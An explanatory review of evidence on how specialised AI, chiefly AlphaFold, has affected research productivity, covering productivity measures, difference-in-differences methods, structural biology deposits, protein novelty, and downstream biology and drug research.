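# Specialised AI and the Speed of Scientific Discovery: Evidence on Research Productivity

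## What specialised AI is and how research productivity is measured

Specialised AI, or narrow AI, is software that learns from data to do one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or ranking molecules by their promise as drugs. Researchers use it in place of slower experiments, simulations and manual work. The best known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Economists have tried to measure how much faster science goes when one of its steps takes almost no effort. Their answers depend on how they define "faster" and how well they separate a tool's effect from the habits of the people who adopt it.

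### Specialised and general-purpose AI

AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the position of each atom in the folded molecule. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes models of this type as answering a single fixed question, so they can predict only the sort of thing that somebody has already measured.

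General-purpose AI is a system that people can use for many different tasks. Today it is usually built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply. ChatGPT, for example, can both summarise a paper and write analysis code.

Despite that breadth, chat models lack AlphaFold's skill at predicting protein shapes. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of proteins without help from other software. They graded the answers by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224. A random walk, a chain that turns in a random direction at every amino acid, scored 0.138 to 0.149 on the same proteins. ESMFold, a specialised program, averaged between 0.76 and 0.91 on the three full test sets those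 proteins came from.

The two kinds of AI are easy to tell apart at the extremes, but the boundary between them has blurred, partly because language models now run specialised programs as tools. Cai and colleagues describe the Virtual Lab, a group of language-model agents with roles such as principal investigator. The agents used AlphaFold-Multimer and other specialised software to refine nanobodies (small antibody fragments). *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) presents a language model that operates Rosetta, a suite of physics-based programs for modelling molecules. This agent matched the best specialised design models on proteins made of ordinary amino acids, and beat expert human baselines on designs with unusual amino acids, for which too little data exists to train a specialised model.

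Developers have also begun to build specialised skills into general language models. Liu and colleagues joined Qwen3.5-9B, a general chat model, to an existing protein structure predictor, so that a user can ask for a structure in English and get coordinates back. The combination scored 0.808 on a set of 334 proteins, compared with 0.842 for the predictor alone. After the protein training, the chat model's accuracy on 350 general exam questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

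Experts draw the line between narrow and general-purpose AI in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "narrow AI" for systems that do one specific task or a few very similar ones. It counts AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, as general-purpose because it handles many classes of molecule and users can adapt it to other jobs. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, lists AlphaFold as narrow. The essay's choice is more practical for measuring the speed of research, because people can use AlphaFold for only one kind of question, whatever others later build from its results.

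Evaluating a mixed system requires finding out which component produced the result, and the final answer may not show this. Cai and colleagues describe a language-model agent that had to identify the gene behind a DNA variant linked to cholesterol. The agent correctly named SORT1 and cited a score from AlphaGenome, a specialised model that predicts how DNA changes affect gene activity. But AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher, so it should not be credited with the correct answer.

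### The steps of a research project

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe a research project as a linear sequence from literature review to finished output, with four stages in between. In their example, a drug-discovery team asks whether a small molecule could bind to a malfunctioning protein and correct it. In the idea stage, the team uses existing knowledge to choose a family of molecules to search and to decide what would count as success. In the design stage, it picks specific molecules from that family, and in the test stage it makes them and measures whether they bind. The team then analyses the measurements and writes up the results. Real projects often return to earlier stages, for example when a design fails and the team moves to a different question.

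Specialised AI contributes more to some steps of research than to others. Agrawal and colleagues see its greatest promise so far in design, where there are too many possibilities for a person to survey but plenty of past data to learn from, and they treat AlphaFold as the main proof that this can work. There is much less data on how to choose a question or judge which surprising result deserves attention. A language model can at least attempt every step, which is one reason studies of general-purpose AI measure such different things from studies of AlphaFold.

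### Four meanings of "AI sped up science"

The claim that AI sped up science can mean that one task became faster, that a whole project finished sooner, that a researcher produced more in a year, or that a field reached better outcomes, such as more drugs that work. People often treat evidence that a task became faster as proof that the field reached better outcomes.

Making one task much faster may shorten the whole project only slightly. In an invented example, a laboratory is looking for enzymes that break down a common plastic. Each project takes 100 weeks: 10 for the question and the idea, 10 for design, 60 for tests, and 20 for analysis and the write-up. A new AI model cuts design from 10 weeks to one. Design is now ten times as fast, but the project still takes 91 weeks, so it finishes 9% sooner. A team that does one project after another completes about 10% more of them in a decade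 and publishes about 10% more papers.

The goal, though, is an enzyme that works at industrial scale, and only one pilot plant can test for that. The plant tests four enzymes a year and already had a waiting list before the model was introduced. With the model, the waiting list grows, but the number of working enzymes per year stays the same. The plant is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. More of the four trials each year would succeed if the model also proposed better enzymes, but a tool can improve either speed or quality without improving the other.

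*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found a gap of this sort in real data. There was more basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold, but no sign so far that early-stage drug development had shifted towards them.

### Research productivity and its decline

Economists have a measure that looks past single tasks. Research productivity is, in general, the amount of results that a given amount of research input brings. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made this precise enough to calculate for computer chips, crops, medicine and whole economies:

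research productivity = growth rate of results ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in a measure such as crop yields. To get the effective number of researchers, the economists divide spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million a year when the wage is $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs only 60 people and spends the rest on equipment. If a laboratory replaces half its staff with computing that costs the same, and its results stay the same, its results per employee double but its research productivity by this definition does not change.

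The best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Their 2017 working paper treats this as steady growth of 35% a year since 1971. The effective number of researchers behind that growth rose by a factor of 18 over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Productivity falls in every variant of the estimate, but the amount depends on whose research spending is counted. It falls by a factor of 8 under a narrow definition of semiconductor research, and by a factor of 347 for Intel alone. For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

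This measure is demanding because productivity stays level only if the same number of people can sustain the same *percentage* growth. Agrawal and colleagues point out that results per scientist can rise while the Bloom measure falls, as happened with chips. In round numbers, if 100 researchers improve a chip of 1,000 transistors by 35%, they add 350 transistors, or 3.5 each. If 1,800 researchers improve a chip of one billion transistors by 35%, they add 350 million, or about 194,000 each. By the Bloom measure, the later group is 18 times less productive.

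Researchers also dispute what has declined. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending went up. The link between a firm's patent growth and the growth of its output per worker stayed fairly steady, which counts against the possibility that patents have become more trivial. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for. If patents are a fair count of ideas, this evidence suggests that ideas come as readily as before and that the problem is in how they turn into economic growth.

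Claims about AI depend just as much on which result is measured. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) compare five common measures. They find that papers per researcher, the share of citations, and speed in writing and coding experiments rise with AI use, but novelty and the number of breakthroughs show no comparable gains. They conclude that gains for individual scientists are well documented, but a speedup of the research system as a whole is not.

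### Difference-in-differences and selection effects

Besides a good measure of productivity, a study needs an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. Scientists who use AI may publish more because of it, or they may have already published more before they adopted it, which is one form of selection effect.

Most economic studies of AlphaFold address this with difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in an affected group with how it changed in an unaffected one. Suppose an AI tool is released and some scientists adopt it. The table gives invented figures for the average number of papers per scientist in the three years before and the three years after.

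| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Non-users | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Gap between the groups | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the tool's effect by subtracting the change among non-users from the change among users. Users gained 4 papers and non-users gained 3, so the estimated effect is one paper. Comparing the two groups only in the years after the tool would give 3 papers, which is too high because users were already 2 papers ahead before they had it. Following only the users would give 4, which is too high because it ignores the gain non-users made without the tool, perhaps because journals multiplied.

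That last step assumes that users would also have gained 3 papers without the tool, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The two groups can start at different levels, as they do in the table, as long as they would have changed by the same amount. *Understanding Difference-in-differences methods to evaluate policy effects with staggered adoption* (2024), a methods paper on health policy, notes that nobody can test this assumption directly with two groups and two periods. With data from more years before the tool came out, a researcher can at least check whether the groups were changing by the same amount then.

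Passing that check is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) includes a case in which the difference-in-differences estimate differed from the correct answer, known from an experiment, even though the earlier trends showed no sign of a problem. The same could happen with scientists. Suppose many of them adopt the tool in the year they win a large grant, because the grant pays for somebody to learn it. Their earlier record looks like everybody else's. If the grant alone brings one extra paper, it accounts for the whole effect in the table and the tool contributed nothing.

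One remedy is to compare whole fields, so that the groups don't depend on which individuals chose to adopt AI. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu compared structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, with life scientists in other fields before and after AlphaFold2. The structural biologists published no more papers, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%. Here parallel trends means that both groups would have changed alike without AlphaFold2. The assumption would fail if, for example, a new microscope had reached only structural biology in the same years.

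The choice of comparison group can also change the conclusion. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group on innovation policy, found that work building on AlphaFold2 was 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to be cited by a patent. Work building on other frontier advances had a similar advantage, so much of the figure may reflect what happens to research near any frontier, or the kind of scientist who works there, rather than an effect of AI.

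Selection bias can also arise from how a study identifies users. Many studies cannot observe who uses AI, so they look for traces of it in published papers. If every paper had a 10% chance of containing such a trace and AI had no effect on output, a scientist with two papers would have a 19% chance of being counted as an AI user, and a scientist with ten papers would have a 65% chance. The users would have more papers on average than the non-users because each paper gave them another chance to be counted.

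## AlphaFold and laboratory work on protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Its structure is the position of its atoms once it has folded. Researchers want to know the structure because it governs what the protein does. Knowing it can help them work out where a drug could attach or why a mutation stops the protein working.

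Biologists can cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but its shape is much harder to find. Public databases hold sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins. In five decades, laboratories had determined structures for about 130,000 of them, or less than 0.1%. This laboratory work continued after Google DeepMind put predicted structures online in July 2021, although it had seemed possible that much of it would stop. Economists disagree about how the work changed.

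### What it takes to determine a structure

The first protein structure took more than twenty years to determine. John Kendrew's team finished its model of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, in 1958 (Harvard Medicine, 2024). Determining a structure by experiment now takes months to years, and *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $100,000 to $300,000. Researchers must get living cells to make the protein and then purify enough of it to measure, and many attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, streamlined this work to produce structures in bulk, but fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up with a structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

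About three quarters of recent protein structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and record how the rays scatter. Growing the crystal can be frustrating. David Wych explains in a blog post that if a protein normally sits in a cell membrane, researchers must first strip the membrane away with detergent, which can make the protein unstable.

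The scattering pattern also lacks the phase of each scattered wave, meaning where the wave is in its cycle of peaks and troughs. It records only how strong each wave is, and researchers cannot compute the shape that produced the pattern without the phases.

Researchers usually get around this problem with molecular replacement. They take the known structure of a similar protein, work out how it would have to sit in the crystal to match the data, and use the phases it would produce. This gives them a rough picture of their own protein, which they then correct against the measurements. In the data that Hill and Stein studied, researchers used molecular replacement for almost 90% of X-ray structures. For the method to work, somebody must already have solved the structure of a similar protein. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their amino acid sequence.

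The other main method is cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, which accounts for about a fifth of recent structures. Researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice, photograph them with an electron microscope and combine hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map. They then fit the atoms into the map. Cryo-EM needs no crystals and works well for large proteins and membrane proteins, but the instruments cost millions of dollars.

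### From sequence to predicted structure

AlphaFold2 relies mainly on evolutionary evidence. Given a protein's sequence, it looks up related sequences from other species and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein in each row and matching positions in the same column. The most useful columns are those that change together. If a mutation at position 20 tends to come with a mutation at position 85 across many species, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so that a change at one does harm unless the other changes to fit.

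A neural network uses these patterns to estimate the distances between the amino acids and their relative orientations. It revises its estimates several times and then gives coordinates for the whole protein. It can also use the structure of a similar protein as a template, but Hill and Stein cite tests by AlphaFold2's developers in which it did nearly as well without any.

The developers trained the network on PDB structures released before the end of April 2018. They also used it to predict structures for sequences with no solved structure, and added the most confident predictions to the training data.

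AlphaFold's public test was CASP, a contest in which groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. The main score measures, roughly, the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to the right position. The contest's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

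AlphaFold2 also gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the prediction is around that point. Above 90, both the protein's backbone and the side chains that stick out from it should be reliable. Between 70 and 90, users can rely on the backbone. A stretch of the protein that scores below 50 often has no fixed shape. Proteins with few known relatives tend to get lower scores because AlphaFold2 has fewer mutations to compare.

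A high confidence score applies only to local structure. AlphaFold2 can predict two parts of a protein with high confidence while their relative position remains uncertain, so it separately estimates the error in that position.

In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. A year later, the database held more than 200 million structures.

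### Experiments continued, with predictions as a starting point

Hill and Stein looked for a drop in laboratory work after the release. Leaving out Covid-19 proteins and batches of near-duplicates, they counted 61,638 structures that researchers deposited in the PDB between 2017 and early 2024. The number of deposits did not fall. The number of papers reporting new structures held steady, as did the number of those papers in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Near the end of the period, over 60% of deposits used data that laboratories had collected after the predictions came out, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

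These counts rule out a collapse in deposits, but they have no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without AlphaFold2. Deposits might have grown faster, for example.

After AlphaFold's release, researchers changed how they got from X-ray data to a structure. They can use a predicted structure as the starting model in molecular replacement, so they no longer need somebody to have solved a similar protein first. Before the release, they used the method for just under half of the X-ray structures that had no detectable similarity to any solved protein, and that share then rose by 21 percentage points. The share rose by 12 points for proteins that were up to 33% similar to a solved one. It rose by only 5 to 7 points for closer matches, because researchers already used the method for about nine in ten of them.

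Researchers usually report which model they started from, and before AlphaFold2 over 98% of these models came from the PDB. By early 2024, AlphaFold models were the starting point for more than half of the structures without a solved relative above the 30% threshold, compared with 10% of the rest. This is unusually direct evidence for an effect of AI on research, because the scientists recorded using the tool.

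However, the proteins that AlphaFold2 helped with most were a small minority. About 87% of the structures in the data already had a solved relative with more than 30% sequence identity, so most crystallographers had a workable starting model before AlphaFold2 existed.

None of this measures how much time laboratories saved. A later version of the paper apparently includes survey evidence. *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is hostile to the AI industry, reports that the share of researchers' time spent determining structures fell from 47% to 40%. That could mean each structure takes less work, or that researchers have shifted some effort to other tasks.

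### Why predictions did not replace experiments

One reason is that AlphaFold2 is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. Hill and Stein describe a 2024 study in which Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared around 100 predictions with experimental structures. About 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Such errors may not matter to someone who wants the protein's general shape, but they matter a lot to a chemist fitting a drug into one small pocket. Paul Adams, a member of the team, told Berkeley Lab that the models can be very good, but not always, even at high confidence.

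The later version of Hill and Stein's paper, as quoted in the AAUP-NC essay, includes a survey of structural biologists on whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation. Of those who answered, 29% said never and 42% said usually not. Only 6% said always or most of the time.

Another problem is that many proteins switch between shapes as they work, while AlphaFold2 typically predicts just one. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) reviewed how AlphaFold handles proteins that can fold in more than one way. It often predicts one of the shapes accurately, but it tends to predict the others wrongly or with low confidence, if at all. AIhub's *Towards experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by guiding the program with experimental data. If that works, laboratories will have another reason to take measurements.

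A protein's shape can also change when it binds to a drug, a strand of DNA or a metal ion, or when its surroundings become more acidic. Researchers often want to know the shape under particular conditions like these. Experiments can recreate them, but AlphaFold2 predicts the protein chain without them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together with many other molecules, so this gap has narrowed since the period Hill and Stein studied.

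A prediction and an experiment can be more useful together than either is alone. Experiments have errors too, as Ryan Hill points out in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), and researchers can be more confident in a structure when both methods support it.

Another explanation is that structural biologists may keep doing experiments that are no longer worth the money, because they spent years learning the techniques and many have tenure. Hill and Stein count the steady flow of papers in top journals as some evidence against this, but it is fairly weak because the referees usually come from the same field. Yu found that lead authors on structure papers became more experienced on average after the arrival of AI. That would fit a field in which established scientists carry on while fewer newcomers join, although it could have other causes.

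### Whether laboratories turned to new proteins

The number of experiments can stay steady while their subjects change a great deal. Three studies from 2026 looked at this more closely, and their findings appear at first to contradict each other.

Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. They measured AlphaFold2's coverage of each protein as the share of its amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. They used difference-in-differences, with coverage as a continuous measure instead of two groups, to test whether deposits grew more after 2021 for proteins that AlphaFold2 covered well. They adjusted for other influences on the trend, such as the protein's length and how much attention it had received before 2017.

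Deposits rose by 41% for a fully covered protein compared with one that had no coverage. Follow-up deposits, which are further structures of proteins that laboratories had already solved, rose by 64%. This comparison is extreme, because average coverage is 87% and hardly any proteins have coverage near zero. The differences between proteins typical of the top and bottom quarters for coverage were 14% for deposits and 21% for follow-up deposits.

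Much of the extra follow-up work provided information that AlphaFold2 leaves out. Deposits that showed a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, and those that showed one with a biologically relevant molecule attached rose by 22%. Deposits that only confirmed what was already known rose most, by 176%. Mohnen and Gans suggest that researchers may be checking important predictions, but they can't rule out that AlphaFold2 has just made it easy to repeat old work.

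First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Mohnen and Gans estimate a 31% fall, but they treat it with caution because they also found a decline when they tested 2016 as a false release date for AlphaFold2. The first structures that laboratories produced were more often of proteins similar to ones already solved. The rate of first structures for a whole cluster of related sequences fell by 49%, and the rate of structures with a fold not yet in the PDB fell by 62%.

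According to Hill and Stein's summary of *AI in the Lab* (2026), Jerry Qian found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially those whose structures few other researchers needed. One would expect this if predictions replaced experiments in the easy cases.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They grouped PDB entries into clusters of proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same cluster more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the share of novel structures in an average project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued. The change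 was concentrated among proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence.

| | What is compared | What is measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | The field before and after July 2021 | Number of deposits, and AlphaFold2's confidence for the proteins studied | No fall in deposits and almost no change in confidence |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with more and less coverage | Deposits per protein, split into first structures and follow-ups | More follow-ups, no rise in first structures, fewer new folds |
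| Qian | Very well predicted proteins and others | Which proteins laboratories study | A move away from very well predicted proteins |
| Sun and colleagues | The field after AlphaFold2 and its earlier trend | Share of a project's structures from clusters without an earlier structure | A long decline in novelty stopped |

### How far the findings conflict

Hill and Stein saw no clear change in the total number of experiments, while Mohnen and Gans report a rise of 41%. Both can be right, because difference-in-differences measures a gap between groups. Suppose laboratories deposit 100 structures a year of well covered proteins and 100 of poorly covered ones, then switch 17 projects from the second group to the first after AlphaFold2. The numbers become 117 and 83, which puts the first group 41% ahead of the second, although the total is still 200. So the 41% is evidence of where laboratories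 worked, but it doesn't establish that they produced more structures overall.

The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to improvements in cryo-EM, which made it easier to study large proteins and membrane proteins that AlphaFold2 happens to predict less well. That is plausible, but the 41% estimate may be wrong if the adjustments don't fully remove the effect of better microscopes.

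Qian found laboratories moving away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, while Mohnen and Gans found them moving towards such proteins. Part of this apparent conflict comes from how the studies measure prediction quality. Qian looked at proteins with an average confidence above 90 and made comparisons within narrow classes of protein. Mohnen and Gans count every amino acid above 70, so a protein that scores 75 throughout is fully covered in their data but not especially well predicted in Qian's. The results also differ by laboratory method. According to Mohnen and Gans, the fall that Qian found was in X-ray work. In their own data, cryo-EM deposits clearly rose, by 68%, while the change in X-ray deposits could not be distinguished from zero.

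Hill and Stein looked for the same shift across the whole field. The average AlphaFold2 confidence for the proteins that laboratories solved fell by one point, which is tiny compared with the typical variation of about ten points between proteins. A shift within narrow classes of proteins could easily fail to show up in this average.

The disagreement about novelty is harder to settle and is partly about definitions. Suppose a laboratory solves the structure of a mouse protein that nobody has solved before and that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved human protein. Sun and colleagues would normally count the structure as novel, because the match is below 70%. Mohnen and Gans would count it as a first structure for that protein but not for its cluster, since they cluster proteins at 50%. It would almost certainly not have a new fold, because proteins that share more than 30% of their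 sequence nearly always fold alike. If laboratories took on more proteins like this one and fewer unusual ones, novelty would not fall by Sun and colleagues' definition, but new folds would become rarer.

The two teams also measure change differently. Sun and colleagues compare the novel share of projects after AlphaFold2 with its earlier trend, while Mohnen and Gans compare averages before and after the release for proteins with different coverage. Suppose the share was 60%, 58%, 56% and 54% in the four years before the release, and then stayed at 54%. Sun and colleagues would report an improvement, because the share had stopped falling. But 54% is still below the earlier average of 57%, so Mohnen and Gans could report a decline if well covered proteins had been losing novelty faster than the others. Their 2016 test suggests that something like this was happening, although they found no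 clear sign of it in the years just before the release.

The two studies still partly conflict, because Sun and colleagues found the improvement mainly among proteins with high-confidence predictions, where Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures. The samples also differ, since Mohnen and Gans study only proteins that were in a curated database before 2017, whereas Sun and colleagues use the whole PDB except for Covid research. A good next step would be to apply one team's definition of novelty to the other team's comparison.

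The trend-based estimate assumes that novelty would otherwise have kept falling in a straight line, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at about the same time. They try to support the estimate by showing that papers citing AlphaFold2 study 38% more novel proteins than other papers, and that papers not citing it show no break in trend. But scientists with unusual proteins have the most to gain from AlphaFold2, so they are more likely to cite it. This would raise novelty among papers that cite AlphaFold2 and lower it among those that don't, even if nobody had changed topic.

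The same problem affects the finding, in Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding how will they fuse*, that AlphaFold2 users are more likely to deposit structures unlike any known ones. Sun and colleagues' own evidence shows that users differ from other researchers. Structures in papers that cite AlphaFold2 fit their X-ray data less well on average, but the difference disappears among structures with equally sharp data, which suggests that researchers turn to AlphaFold2 when a protein is difficult.

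Together, the studies give good reason to think that AlphaFold2 made unusual proteins easier to solve for researchers who wanted to solve them. They give much weaker evidence that it shifted laboratories as a whole toward unexplored proteins. Under the strictest definition of unexplored, new folds, the only available estimate suggests the opposite.

### What later AI will learn from

Laboratories' choice of experiments also affects future AI models, because AlphaFold2 was trained on the PDB and its successors will be too. Mohnen and Gans worry about a feedback loop. If AI makes it more attractive to study familiar proteins, laboratories will deposit more structures of those proteins, and the next generation of AI will have little data on others. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a laboratory that solves an unfamiliar protein bears the full cost, while much of the benefit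 may go to whoever trains the next model.

In Mohnen and Gans's data, laboratories are producing more examples of proteins changing shape or binding to other molecules, which newer models try to predict, and fewer examples of new folds. The researchers did not test whether this makes later models better or worse.

The damage may be limited. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the researcher couteiral doubts that a shortage of structures is holding newer models back, given how much money their developers could spend on getting more. AlphaFold2 also works well far from known structures. Mohnen and Gans found that its coverage of a protein depends strongly on how many related sequences are known and hardly at all on how distant the nearest solved protein is. For most proteins, then, cheap DNA sequencing can make up for missing experiments. The loop should do the most harm for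 proteins with neither close relatives nor solved neighbours, because a model has almost no other information about them.

Mohnen and Gans suggest that funders or AI developers could pay laboratories to study such proteins. The Protein Structure Initiative is a precedent, as it picked targets from large protein families with no known structure. It paid roughly $66,000 to $138,000 for each structure that reached the PDB.

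## Biology that builds on predicted protein structures

Most biologists who use protein structures do not determine the structures themselves. They study what a protein does in the cell, which other proteins it touches or how a mutation in it causes disease, and a structure helps them form and test ideas. AlphaFold2 gave them a predicted structure for almost any protein they might study. If a lack of structures had been holding them back, research should then have shifted toward proteins that previously had none.

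### A natural experiment on half a million proteins

Hill and Stein tested this with Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database of proteins. Of the 546,646 proteins they used, only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release in July 2021. AlphaFold's predictions added little information about those proteins but a lot about most of the others. This made the release a natural experiment, an unplanned event that affects one group much more than another. Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences to compare how research changed after the release for proteins with and without an earlier experimental structure.

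Swiss-Prot's curators link each protein to papers that add solid evidence about it. Hill and Stein's counts of these papers exclude those about structures themselves, so they cover the rest of biology. One paper they describe came from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies fertilisation in zebrafish. The team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no experimentally solved structure and no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea.

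Between 2017 and 2020, solved proteins had an average of 4.83 papers each and unsolved proteins had 0.55. Because of this gap, Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of paper counts. If research on every protein grew by 20%, solved proteins would gain about one paper each and unsolved proteins about a tenth of a paper, which would wrongly look like a shift away from unsolved proteins. The method assumes that research on both groups would have grown by the same percentage without AlphaFold2, and the two did follow similar trends before the release. The predictions were about equally good for both groups, with an average confidence of 88 for solved proteins and 87 for unsolved ones.

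### More research on unsolved proteins

From 2022 to 2024, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones. The lower figure comes from counting a paper in full for every protein it covers, and the higher one from counting only papers about a single protein. By 2024 the relative increase had reached 35% to 40%. The increase appeared first in papers on what proteins do, then from about 2023 in papers on disease, on interactions between proteins and on when cells make a protein.

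These increases are relative. The number of papers in the database fell for both groups after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Curators need time to add new papers, so much of the fall is probably due to a backlog. A backlog would not bias the comparison if it affected both groups equally. But if curators dealt first with papers on little-known proteins, part of the measured shift would reflect their priorities.

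Sun and colleagues found a similar shift without relying on these curators. They used software to find gene names in the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers, and a language model to pick out 248,191 papers that seemed to use structural information. The share of those papers about genes without an experimental structure had been falling until 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend, a relative increase of 22%. It also rose by 5.2 points compared with papers that mention genes but use no structures. Human genes that scientists had neglected, given their biological properties, gained 29%.

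This study has a different weakness, which is that the share of papers using structures that are about unsolved proteins could rise even if no biologist changed topic. Suppose a biologist was going to study an unsolved protein anyway. Before 2021 she had no structure to use, so her paper would have counted in the comparison group. After 2021 she looks up the AlphaFold prediction, and the same paper counts as one that uses structures. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by counting papers on a protein whether or not they use a structure. Since the two studies have different weaknesses and still agree, the shift is probably real, although its size is less certain.

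A biologist with a good enough prediction can study an unfamiliar protein without waiting for anyone to determine its structure. Biologists can therefore shift toward unfamiliar proteins even though Mohnen and Gans found that structural biology laboratories moved toward familiar ones.

### Evidence that AlphaFold2 was the cause

Something other than AlphaFold2 could have pushed biologists toward unsolved proteins around 2021, so Hill and Stein looked at which papers cited the main AlphaFold publications. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited them about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, as one would expect if AlphaFold2 caused the shift.

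However, the citations are too few to account for the size of the increase. About 2% of all protein papers cited AlphaFold in 2024, which puts the figure for papers on unsolved proteins between 2% and 3%. A relative increase of 35% would mean that roughly a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins were additional. AlphaFold2 could explain all of them only if most of the scientists it influenced didn't cite it. Hill and Stein suspect that many users don't, but other causes may have contributed to the increase.

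A second test used the fact that DeepMind's database leaves out proteins with up to about 15 amino acids. Hill and Stein compared these with slightly longer proteins that did get a prediction, using only proteins without an experimental structure. Research on the proteins with predictions grew much faster. The plausible range for the relative increase in 2024 runs from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the test supports the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size.

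The main estimate also depends on which proteins count as solved. Some unsolved proteins had a relative with a known structure, which already gave biologists a rough idea of their shape. When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if a protein at least 30% similar to it had a known structure, the increase shrank to between 7% and 17%. Some shrinkage is expected, because the comparison group then includes proteins for which AlphaFold2 did provide new information.

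### No clear change in early drug research

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein and change what it does. Early in a drug project, researchers test which molecules bind to their chosen protein. The protein's structure can help them pick molecules worth testing and improve the ones that bind. Hill and Stein counted the results of such tests in ChEMBL, a public database drawn mainly from published research, and looked for the same shift toward unsolved proteins.

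The study found no sign of an effect on drug research, but the estimate is very noisy. Tests on unsolved proteins rose by 2% relative to tests on solved ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the average in basic research. One reason for the noise is that drug research concentrates on very few proteins. Only about 1% of the proteins in the study had any recorded test between 2017 and 2024, while one protein targeted by many antidepressants has 16,113 results in the database.

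The public record also has large gaps, because drug companies do much of this testing and often never publish it. If companies were the first to act on the new structures, Hill and Stein could easily have missed it. They also had no usable date for about 40% of the results in ChEMBL, so they could not tell whether those results came before or after the release.

If drug research hasn't shifted, Hill and Stein doubt it is because structural biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for drugs. They cite a US government programme which estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, while approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

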